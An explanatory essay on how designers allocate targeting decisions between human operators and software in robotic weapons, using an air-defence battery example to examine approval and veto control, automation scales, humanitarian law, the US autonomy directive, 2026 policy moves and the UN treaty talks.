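# Designing the human role in the targeting algorithms of robotic weapons

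## Targeting decisions and the ways a human can take part

A robotic weapon senses its surroundings, processes the sensor data in software and acts on the result with a missile, a gun or an explosive charge. The targeting algorithm is the part of that software that finds possible targets, classifies them and controls whether the weapon fires. Its designers must decide how a human operator takes part. The algorithm can hold fire until an operator approves, fire unless an operator stops it, or switch between the two depending on the situation. The allocation rule is the part of the design that assigns each targeting decision to a human or to the machine.

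Weapons with such software have existed for decades. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites a 2017 survey, incomplete by its own account, that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and another 50 only advised operators, who then decided. The weapons that can attack unaided, such as some air-defence batteries, mostly protect ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles, and nearly all have an operator who can step in.

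### The steps of an attack

Suppose a battery of interceptor missiles guards a military base. Its radar picks up an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 250 metres a second and sending no identification signal. The aircraft may be a hostile bomber, a friendly jet with a broken transponder or an airliner off its route. Attacking it would involve six steps.

1. Find: the radar detects the aircraft and the software opens a track, a running record of its position and speed.
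2. Identify: the software or an operator compares the track with known types and labels it friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown.
3. Decide: someone, or some line of code, settles that this aircraft is a target and that the battery may and should attack it now.
4. Release: the launcher fires an interceptor.
5. Watch: sensors follow the aircraft and the interceptor while fresh information comes in.
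6. Abort: an operator or the software destroys or diverts the interceptor, or cancels the shots that would have followed.

A human can take part in any one of these steps and none of the others. An officer may choose which part of the sky the radar searches and have no say after that. An operator may press the launch button based on a label that software attached to the track and nobody checked. Official definitions tend to obscure which steps involve a human. When the ICRC writes of weapons that "select" targets, the word covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, which is most of what happens before the launch.

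A human can take part at the start of an attack, by picking the target, or at the end, by firing the weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes an example of each. A human picks the target of a precision-guided munition, which then moves and triggers by itself. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds its own targets with motion detectors, and a human fires it.

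The phrase "in the loop" can be used even more broadly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote in a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017) that at the highest level a human remains in the loop even when a robot fires on its own, because a commander gave the robot its mission. By that definition, every weapon has a human in the loop. Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, includes a chapter on the alliance's targeting process, in which people weigh legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage before any system deploys. Those people make real decisions, but none of them had seen this particular aircraft when they made them. We therefore learn little from being told that a human is involved unless we also know at which step.

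### Approval, veto and full delegation

Most of the argument about robotic weapons concerns the step between deciding to attack and releasing the weapon, which can be arranged in three ways. Under approval control, which many writers call human in the loop, the machine proposes a target and cannot attack until a human approves. Under veto control, or human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a human stops it in time. Under full delegation, or human out of the loop, the machine, once activated, selects and attacks targets without requiring or allowing a human to act.

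Approval and veto can look almost identical in code. Both put the track on a screen, start a clock and accept a yes or a no. If the operator gives no answer, the battery holds fire under approval control but shoots under veto control. A jammed radio link, or an operator busy with twenty other tracks, therefore leads to opposite outcomes in two programs that may differ by a single line. The ICRC similarly says that a software upgrade could be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

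That line of code also determines the weapon's official classification. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the United States definition as the model of the standard view. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it expressly includes weapons that operators can override. The wording that emerged from the treaty talks in 2026 is largely the same but covers only lethal systems. A battery is therefore an autonomous weapon system under veto control but not under approval control.

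The three modes are not a ranking of how much thinking the human does. The United States told the treaty talks, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little if any judgment over the use of force. Part of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can leave an operator formally approving each strike but with little real control.

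ICRC lists three conditions for veto control: the operator must know what is going on, have enough time to intervene and have a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent communication link or a physical switch. If any one of these is missing, the operator is only watching and the decision is fully delegated to the machine. Even when all three are met, ICRC does not regard a human on the loop as a guarantee, since operators may trust the machine too much or shift the moral responsibility onto it.

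### Scales of automation, and an objection to them

Engineers had tried to describe the division of labour between human and computer long before the debate about weapons, and the best-known attempt comes from under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Some jobs needed corrections faster than an operator at the surface could see the picture and send a command back, so the computer had to take over part of the work. The question was how much. Their answer was a scale of ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated more briefly. In substance it runs:

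1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program so determines.
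10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

Approval control sits at level 5 and veto control at level 6. Full delegation takes up the remaining four, which differ mainly in what the operator learns after the event. For a weapon that is a strange distribution. The scale has three grades for the report on a missile that has already flown, and only one for the veto, whether the operator has two seconds to use it or two minutes. (Some later if-then rules for weapons use a scale of five levels instead.)

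A single number also doesn't show which step it describes. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can then set a different level of automation for each stage. Our battery might acquire and analyse radar data with almost no human help, suggest a target but leave the choice to the operator, and launch automatically once the operator has chosen. Finding, identifying, deciding and releasing correspond fairly well to the four stages. Watching and aborting don't match any single stage, because they in effect repeat all four in a hurry while the interceptor is in the air.

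The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The paper that proposed it warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can burden the operator with new coordination tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from what observers find there. If so, a designer who has chosen a level of automation for every stage has described the software but still has to find out how the operator will behave.

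The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and told the Pentagon to give up levels altogether. It complained that the military services had spent a lot of money defining levels of autonomy and got little that helped designers. The Board read the original scale as a vocabulary for describing how human and machine were interacting at a given moment. It said program managers had instead assigned a vehicle one level for a whole mission and treated a higher level as progress. A mission consists of many functions, some running at once, each with its own division of labour between human and machine, and that division changes during the mission. The battery can be at level 10 in tracking and level 5 in launching at the same time. The Board argued that managers who aim for a higher level buy impressive machine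 functions but neglect the joint work of machine and operator, and that the resulting systems break down in conditions nobody foresaw.

The Board had a stake in this, because the Pentagon had asked it to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively. It objected to levels partly because they feed fears of unbounded autonomy. Its technical criticism is still sound, but it applies more to the ladder than to the scale, which can still describe a specific decision clearly, as in "Level 6, for the launch decision, against missiles".

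Instead of using levels of autonomy, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers explicitly assign each cognitive function to the human or the computer. They would examine the assignment by the user's rank, from vehicle operator up to mission commander, by the phase of the mission, and by its effect on five trade-offs. Two of these trade-offs matter most for an air-defence battery. The first is between optimal performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones. Software tuned to recognise known bombers may do that very well but fail when it encounters an airliner with a dead transponder. The second is between efficiency in following a plan and the thoroughness needed to notice that the plan no longer fits. Noticing this is the purpose of watching an interceptor after launch. The other three are between central and distributed action, local and global views of the situation,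 and short-term and long-term goals.

The Board gives drones as an example of an imbalance. Commanders who had expected to run 20 drone patrols came to demand 85, around the clock, and 170 people commonly supported a single patrol. Automation had extended what the aircraft could do and created work for people on the ground that the design had not allowed for.

Trade-offs of this kind are good questions for a design review but are harder to turn into software. A programmer needs an entry for each step, and the five trade-offs don't determine whether the battery should fire at second 90 if the operator has said nothing. The Board offered its framework only as a candidate for others to refine. In his UNODA paper, Arkin approved of the move away from levels and declined to place individual weapons on any scale.

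### What the attacker owes to civilians

An attack must be lawful however the work is divided between human and machine. Three duties in the law of armed conflict affect the design, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. For the battery, this depends on the second step, since an airliner is a civilian object and a bomber is not. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. An attack on a correctly identified bomber may still violate this rule if the wreckage could fall on a town. The duty to take precautions in attack requires planners and operators to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and moments that reduce civilian harm, and cancel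 or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The last two steps matter legally because of this duty to cancel. If a design has no means of aborting, the operator cannot act on what they learn after launch.

Commanders usually add rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. These rules may be stricter than the law. For example, they may forbid firing at any aircraft before it has received a radio warning.

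All these duties require somebody to look ahead, and the ICRC points out that a machine that triggers itself makes this harder. A landmine predictably explodes under a certain weight, but nobody can predict who will step on it. A person who switches the battery to automatic mode in the morning faces a milder version of the same problem, knowing what sort of radar track will set it off but not which aircraft, or when. Limits on the area, duration and type of target reduce that uncertainty, and most weapons now in use depend on them.

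### What an engineer has to specify

An engineer who tries to program the instruction "the operator approves each launch" will find at least four gaps in it.

One design question is who receives the program's request. The person at the screen may lack the authority to shoot down an aircraft, and the officer who has it may be on the telephone. If the program sends the request to both, it needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

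The operator's screen can show only the label "hostile", the label with a confidence figure, or the track itself beside the nearest civilian air route. An operator who sees only the label can approve the software's conclusion but lacks the information to check it.

How long the operator has is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the battery detects an aircraft at distance *d*, must fire before it comes within distance *r*, and the aircraft approaches at speed *v*, the whole decision has to fit into

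*T* = (*d* − *r*) / *v*.

If an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second is detected at 40 kilometres and the last firing point is at 15 kilometres, *T* is 100 seconds. If the software needs 20 of those seconds to classify the track and the launcher needs 5 to prepare, the operator has 75 left, enough for a radio call. For a missile flying at 800 metres a second, *T* drops to 31 seconds and the operator has about 6, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to consider whether to press it. These figures are invented, but the same subtraction applies to any real battery.

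The last case is when no answer arrives. The program must then hold fire and risk the base being hit, shoot and risk killing airline passengers, or pass the request to someone else, which takes time that may not exist. The ICRC suggests designing the weapon so that the operator always gets an alert, and enough time to intervene or authorise, before it starts an attack. This is feasible for the slow aircraft, but for the missile it may mean not firing at all, which defeats the purpose of the battery. An automatic fail-safe, such as shutting down when the link to the operator fails, has the same problem, because stopping can itself be dangerous.

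An engineer who has filled all four gaps has written an allocation rule, at least for this one aircraft. Every such rule raises two questions. The first is whether its author can state the human role precisely enough to code, when a legal term such as "excessive" has no agreed numerical value. The second is whether the coded role works in practice with a real operator who has 75 seconds, or 6.

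## What governments and treaty talks require of the human role

Governments have put parts of the human role in writing. An engineer can read these texts as a customer's specification, identifying each requirement, working out what would count as meeting it, and looking for numbers. The texts are good evidence of what a government has ordered or agreed to, but poor evidence of how its weapons behave, because a designer can meet a loosely worded requirement in very different ways.

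### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the original aimed to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that nobody intended to hit. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, told reporters that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The definition of an autonomous weapon system barely changed. The 2023 text replaces "a human operator" with "an operator", which its glossary defines as a person.

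The current U.S. Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. Its narrower requirements for the interface are more useful to engineers. The interface must make sense to trained operators, show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, report the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

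A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flight of aircraft or column of tanks, but not a class such as "all bombers of type X". The software may find, track and rank candidates, and even time the shot, as long as the operator selects the targets. The air-defence battery in the previous section is therefore semi-autonomous if it only offers approval control, but autonomous if it can also switch to veto control.

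The U.S. Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three to approve it again before fielding. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including purely semi-autonomous ones. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vessel against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only equipment, not people, as targets. A battery that shoots at missiles fits this exemption, but it is less obvious that one shooting at crewed bombers does. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

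So the closest scrutiny falls on weapons in which the operator formally does least. A weapon whose operator approves every strike skips the senior review, even if the operator approves by reflex. The general design duties still apply to that weapon, but only reviewed weapons require a demonstration to senior officials that their interfaces and training allow appropriate judgment. The directive specifies no measure of that judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, would instead treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring at least some targeting software under the rules, regardless of which missile it is used with.

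### One clause as a requirement

One clause of the directive is concrete enough to build. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before it goes on. For the battery, an engineer might write:

> R1. The battery shall attack only inside area *A* and before time *t*, which the commander enters at activation. When the software predicts that an engagement will cross either limit, it shall alert the operator at least *w* seconds beforehand. If the operator has not authorised the engagement to continue before it reaches the limit, the battery shall destroy the interceptor in flight and shall not launch another at that target.

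The clause is stricter than the rest of the directive in requiring the weapon to obtain operator input before continuing. If the operator does not respond, the weapon must stop. A battery that runs under veto control within its limits must therefore switch to approval control when it reaches them.

The engineer alone made many of the other choices in R1, including *w*. In an example that again uses invented figures, the permitted area ends 30 kilometres from the base because an airline route begins there. The battery launches an interceptor at an aircraft 25 kilometres away, which immediately turns round and flees at 250 metres a second. The interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second, so it would catch the aircraft after 25,000 / (1,000 − 250), or about 33 seconds, some 33 kilometres from the base. It would cross the limit after 30 seconds. If the software needs 5 seconds to recognise the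 turn and the self-destruct command needs 2 to take effect, the operator has 23 seconds to decide. Software that responds only to the actual crossing gives the operator no time and destroys the interceptor at the limit. Both programs comply, because the directive does not specify whether a weapon becomes unable to stay within its limits when a breach is likely or when it happens.

The commander sets *A* and *t*, and nothing limits either one. An area the size of an ocean and a time frame of a month would satisfy the clause if the commander intended them. The directive also doesn't specify what the operator should see with the alert, so a flashing "CONTINUE?" would count as a request for input. An operator is anyone who operates the weapon, and the commander may not have given that person the authority to extend the area.

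Testing R1 requires a pass mark. If the true chance of an unauthorised breach is *q* per engagement, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that *q* is below one in a thousand, testers need 0.999^*n* to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3,000 engagements without a breach. Testers can run that many in simulation but not in live firing. The value of the result also depends on how realistically the trials represent the enemy. The Pentagon asks for weapons that work against adaptive adversaries, who would look for cases the trials missed.

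The U.S. Department of Defense gives no value for *q*. It asks for "sufficient confidence" and for failures at "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. It leaves the numbers to its under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set and how "concrete, testable requirements" are written. It is more specific about software updates. Testers use a state transition matrix, a table of a weapon's operating states and the possible moves between them. A change to this matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. An update that moves the battery from approval to veto control whenever more than ten tracks appear would change the matrix, even if the programmer altered only one line of code.

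A survey of Pentagon projects suggests that these duties do not always reach the requirements from which engineers work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials building ten AI projects for the Pentagon, some of them for identifying targets automatically. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches the tenets had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also deal with oversight and verification in general, with little about an operator's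 part in an attack.

### Changes in Washington in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders set out to deploy military AI faster. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

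On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and, as CSIS notes, to review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to object to the pace. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, civilian harm and enemy manipulation of hastily fielded weapons (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending.

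The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Its public effort has gone into organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, reports a schedule for a new headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. The deadlines it lists concern a commander's nomination, robotics careers and talks with Congress about the command's powers. The 2023 directive is still the latest text on the human role that an engineer outside the department can consult.

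In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

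These phrases are too vague to yield an allocation rule. A human who monitors may have a usable veto or may only watch. Even the description of current practice is imprecise, since under approval control the machine often starts the process by proposing a target. The chapter also sets no requirement. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them. Asked about it, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This need not contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the doctrine does show the direction in which the human role is expected to move.

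Britain may be making a similar move, but the evidence is very thin. A Russian article about the American doctrine, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, ends with one line citing a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This secondhand line does not establish that Britain has made a decision, or on what terms, so inferring a British requirement from it would be unwise.

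Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in the US Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which defines its central term as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context in which the weapon operates, to supervise and stop it, and to make sure that it complies with the law. The bill then lists design requirements, all of which apply only as far as practicable. Supervision, intervention and a fail-safe return to manual control are required only "when appropriate given system design". A designer who builds a weapon without a radio link could therefore argue that intervention is not appropriate for that design. Two other requirements do not have this exception. The weapon must give operators enough information about its status and decision logic to exercise control, and it must keep records of target data, logic and operator actions for later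 review.

Kelly's provisions on testing are more useful to an engineer. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets without human supervision before the department could field it. The director would also have to publish test standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well human and machine perform together. A central repository would collect incidents, including cases in which the software chose a target against the commander's intent and nobody fired. These records would give some idea of how often operators catch the machine's mistakes.

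The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill, and more of one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require supervision, means of intervention, fail-safes and records of target selection. It would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive and leave the details to the department. None of this was law in the summer of 2026, and Liang thought final passage uncertain. Much of the scheme depends on the testing office, which was facing a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

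### The UN experts' report

The treaty talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, spoke of agreement among 128 states.

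The experts argued at length over which verbs belong in the definition. The chair's 2025 draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without intervention by a human user in those tasks, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a controversy over the word "identify". By December 2025 the word was in the group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Each extra verb narrows the definition. If an operator labels tracks as hostile, and a battery picks from the labelled tracks and fires by itself, the battery selects and engages but does not identify. A government's lawyer could argue that it falls outside the three-verb definition. Under the US definition it would be an autonomous weapon, unless the labels amount to selection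 by the operator. Lundgren and Wood nevertheless consider the 2026 wording close to the US definition.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report to diplomats a week after its adoption. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records his account of what the experts agreed. Besides the definition, the elements affirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and require control and human judgment so that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. They also set out how people exercise that control, list measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and deal with responsibility. The risk measures depend on a further requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

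Negotiators removed much from the draft report in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions. The final version doesn't mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those last four were the most practical part of the draft for a test engineer. Reliability can be measured as a failure rate, and traceability requires a log that an investigator can follow. Predictability is how closely the weapon's behavior matches what operators expect, and the final version partly preserves it by requiring that people can understand the weapon's effects. An engineer can still test for all four, but can no longer cite the report as the reason when a project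 manager wants to cut the tests.

The element on human control is the one that bears most directly on an allocation rule. As a requirement for the battery, it might read:

> R2. Before the battery launches, a person with authority to refuse shall have at least *s* seconds and information *I* to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. That person shall be able to cancel the attack until the interceptor can no longer be diverted or destroyed.

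Designers have to guess even the step at which a human must judge. The Turkish delegation said, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control at every phase. On that reading, two different batteries could comply. In one, an officer looks at each aircraft for up to 75 seconds before approving a launch. In the other, a commander spends an hour in the morning choosing the area, the hours and the types of target, and nobody judges any particular aircraft. The commander has far more time than the officer but far less information, because the aircraft has not yet appeared. A text that mentions only control and judgment gives designers no way to weigh the extra time against the missing information.

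If the human judges each launch, which weapons are acceptable depends on the value of *s*. If *s* is 20 seconds, the battery may engage the slow aircraft but not the missile, for which the operator had only 6 seconds. If *s* is 5 seconds, it may engage both, but it is hard to see how anyone could consider where the wreckage would fall in that time. *I* might be a label, a confidence figure or a map of the villages underneath. A conscript who can press "refuse" but expects to be punished for it still has enough authority to meet the literal wording of R2.

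An engineer could still test the human role by mixing recorded airliner tracks, wrongly labelled hostile, into an exercise and counting how many attacks on them the operators stop. But In den Bosch's account of the elements does not include the share they must stop for the human role to count as control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted rules that depend less on estimates. In its working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers. This would exclude objects that become targets only through their location or use, such as a farmhouse with soldiers inside. The restriction is fairly easy to specify in software because a tank can be identified by its appearance,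 whereas a farmhouse's status can change within an hour. The ICRC had nevertheless welcomed the August draft for capturing much of the substance of the talks.

### An instrument of undecided form

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. The parties gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will continue to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it considered a missed opportunity.

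In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty, Anews reports. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution with a broader wording, which called for negotiating an instrument. Under the consensus rule, a determined minority can still block a decision, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

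Austria, like the lawyers, argued in the September meeting transcribed by the United Nations that without common rules each state will interpret existing law in its own way, and that these differences will erode the law. It wanted a protocol that separates the acceptable from the unacceptable, and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. They also feared unlawful killings for which no one would be held accountable. According to Anews, the UN human rights office worried that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Many of these advocates also object on moral grounds to machines that decide to kill, however accurate the weapons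 are.

Russia replied at the same meeting that international law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that nobody has given convincing reasons for additional preventive restrictions. It accepts human control as an important means of complying with the law but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. If it is right, banning them too early would lead to deaths they could have prevented. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument too, and regards consensus documents as a record of where states agree. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and for continued military and technical expertise in the talks, and did not argue against binding rules on that occasion. The best argument for this patient approach is that the major military powers are taking part in the talks. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly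 as another possible forum, where no single state could block a treaty, but the states that build many of the weapons might then decline to join it.

Both camps accept that humanitarian law governs these weapons and that humans must keep some control. One way to test Russia's position is to ask whether any proposed rule would forbid an attack that existing law allows. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would, because the law of armed conflict permits attacks on combatants and does not generally require a human to carry them out. Legal form matters a great deal for that ban, but less for the current element on human control. A binding protocol with the September wording would oblige a government to ensure control and judgment, but its engineers would still have to choose *s*, *I* and the person who may refuse, and other governments would find it hard to show that those choices were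 wrong. Under one proposal, states would negotiate the choices themselves, as if-then rules that set the human role for each kind of situation.

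## Rules that match the human role to the situation

*What makes human control over weapon systems “meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) suggested that states agree on if-then rules for human control of weapons. The "if" part of a rule describes a situation, and the "then" part names the least human control that a weapon must have in it. These rules would replace the search by negotiators in Geneva for one description of human control to cover every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. They wanted to give some content to "meaningful human control", a phrase much used in the talks for the demand that people control attacks in practice as well as on paper.

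Three kinds of property go into the "if" part. What-properties describe the mission: whether it is defensive or offensive, whether people chose the targets in advance, and whether the targets are people, crewed vehicles or unoccupied equipment. Where-properties describe the place, above all whether civilians, civilian objects or friendly forces are there. How-properties are features that make the weapon harder to predict or control, such as loitering (circling over an area in search of targets), coordinating with other weapons in a swarm, or relying on decision-making learned from data.

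The "then" part picks one of five levels:

- L1. A human finds and selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2. Software offers several possible targets, and a human picks among them.
- L3. Software selects the target, and the weapon attacks only after a human approves.
- L4. Software selects the target and attacks, while a human watches and can override or abort.
- L5. Software selects targets and attacks according to goals that people set at planning or activation, and nobody takes part after that.

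L3 is approval control, L4 is veto control and L5 is full delegation. A lower number means more human control.

The default is L1 or L2. Any looser control requires an exception that states have agreed on for particular types and uses of weapons. Under any exception, the human must still be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians, answer for an attack that breaks the law, and make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

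Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest which exceptions could be allowed. L3 is enough for a planned attack on a military objective that people have already located, because they made the targeting decision during planning. The operator only has to confirm that no change since then has made the attack unlawful. L3 is also enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places such as deserts and the high seas, if no civilians are there. A human still has to check the target, because an enemy soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender.

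Supervision at L4 may be enough control for weapons that only defend, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming rockets, because their task is so narrow. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that nobody has seriously disputed that these weapons are lawful. They concede in a footnote that the operator may be unable to follow a split-second engagement, and suggest a special display, such as one that colours incoming objects by their similarity to known projectiles.

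Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making always count in favour of L1 or L2. L5 is enough only if the limits of space and time are so tight that every targeting decision can be traced back to a person. A pilot who fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, so this counts as L1. The exception for L5 does not cover Britain's Brimstone missile when it searches a designated "kill box" and picks its own targets there. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that this case is borderline, since an operator would not fire a missile into a box that seemed empty. But they point out that an earlier Brimstone, which could only work this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a human select the target.

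### One standard for every weapon

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chairs ICRAC, devised the five levels but would allow far less. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he accepts level 1, accepts level 2 if the operator has the time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the other three.

Sharkey argues that judging whether a target is legitimate takes slow, deliberate reasoning, which stress or hurry easily disrupts. An operator under pressure falls back on the fast, automatic reasoning that is fine for riding a bicycle, and so suppresses doubt, invents intentions and ignores evidence that is not on the screen. A man firing a rifle looks hostile, for example, but a longer look might show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey therefore sets five conditions for every attack. The operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area,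 be able to notice and react to changes since planning, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to abort.

The case for applying these conditions everywhere is strong. The duties to verify a target and to weigh civilian harm apply to every attack, and operators need time to think even when a weapon is classed as defensive. Under a single standard, governments also gain nothing by stretching the definition of a defensive weapon. People who object to any killing by machines have a further reason to want a single standard. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, holds that a machine should not make life-and-death decisions even if it could obey the law of war.

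The fast missile from the first section leaves no time for deliberation in its 6 seconds, so Sharkey's standard prohibits the battery from shooting. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too strict for a weapon that only shoots down incoming munitions.

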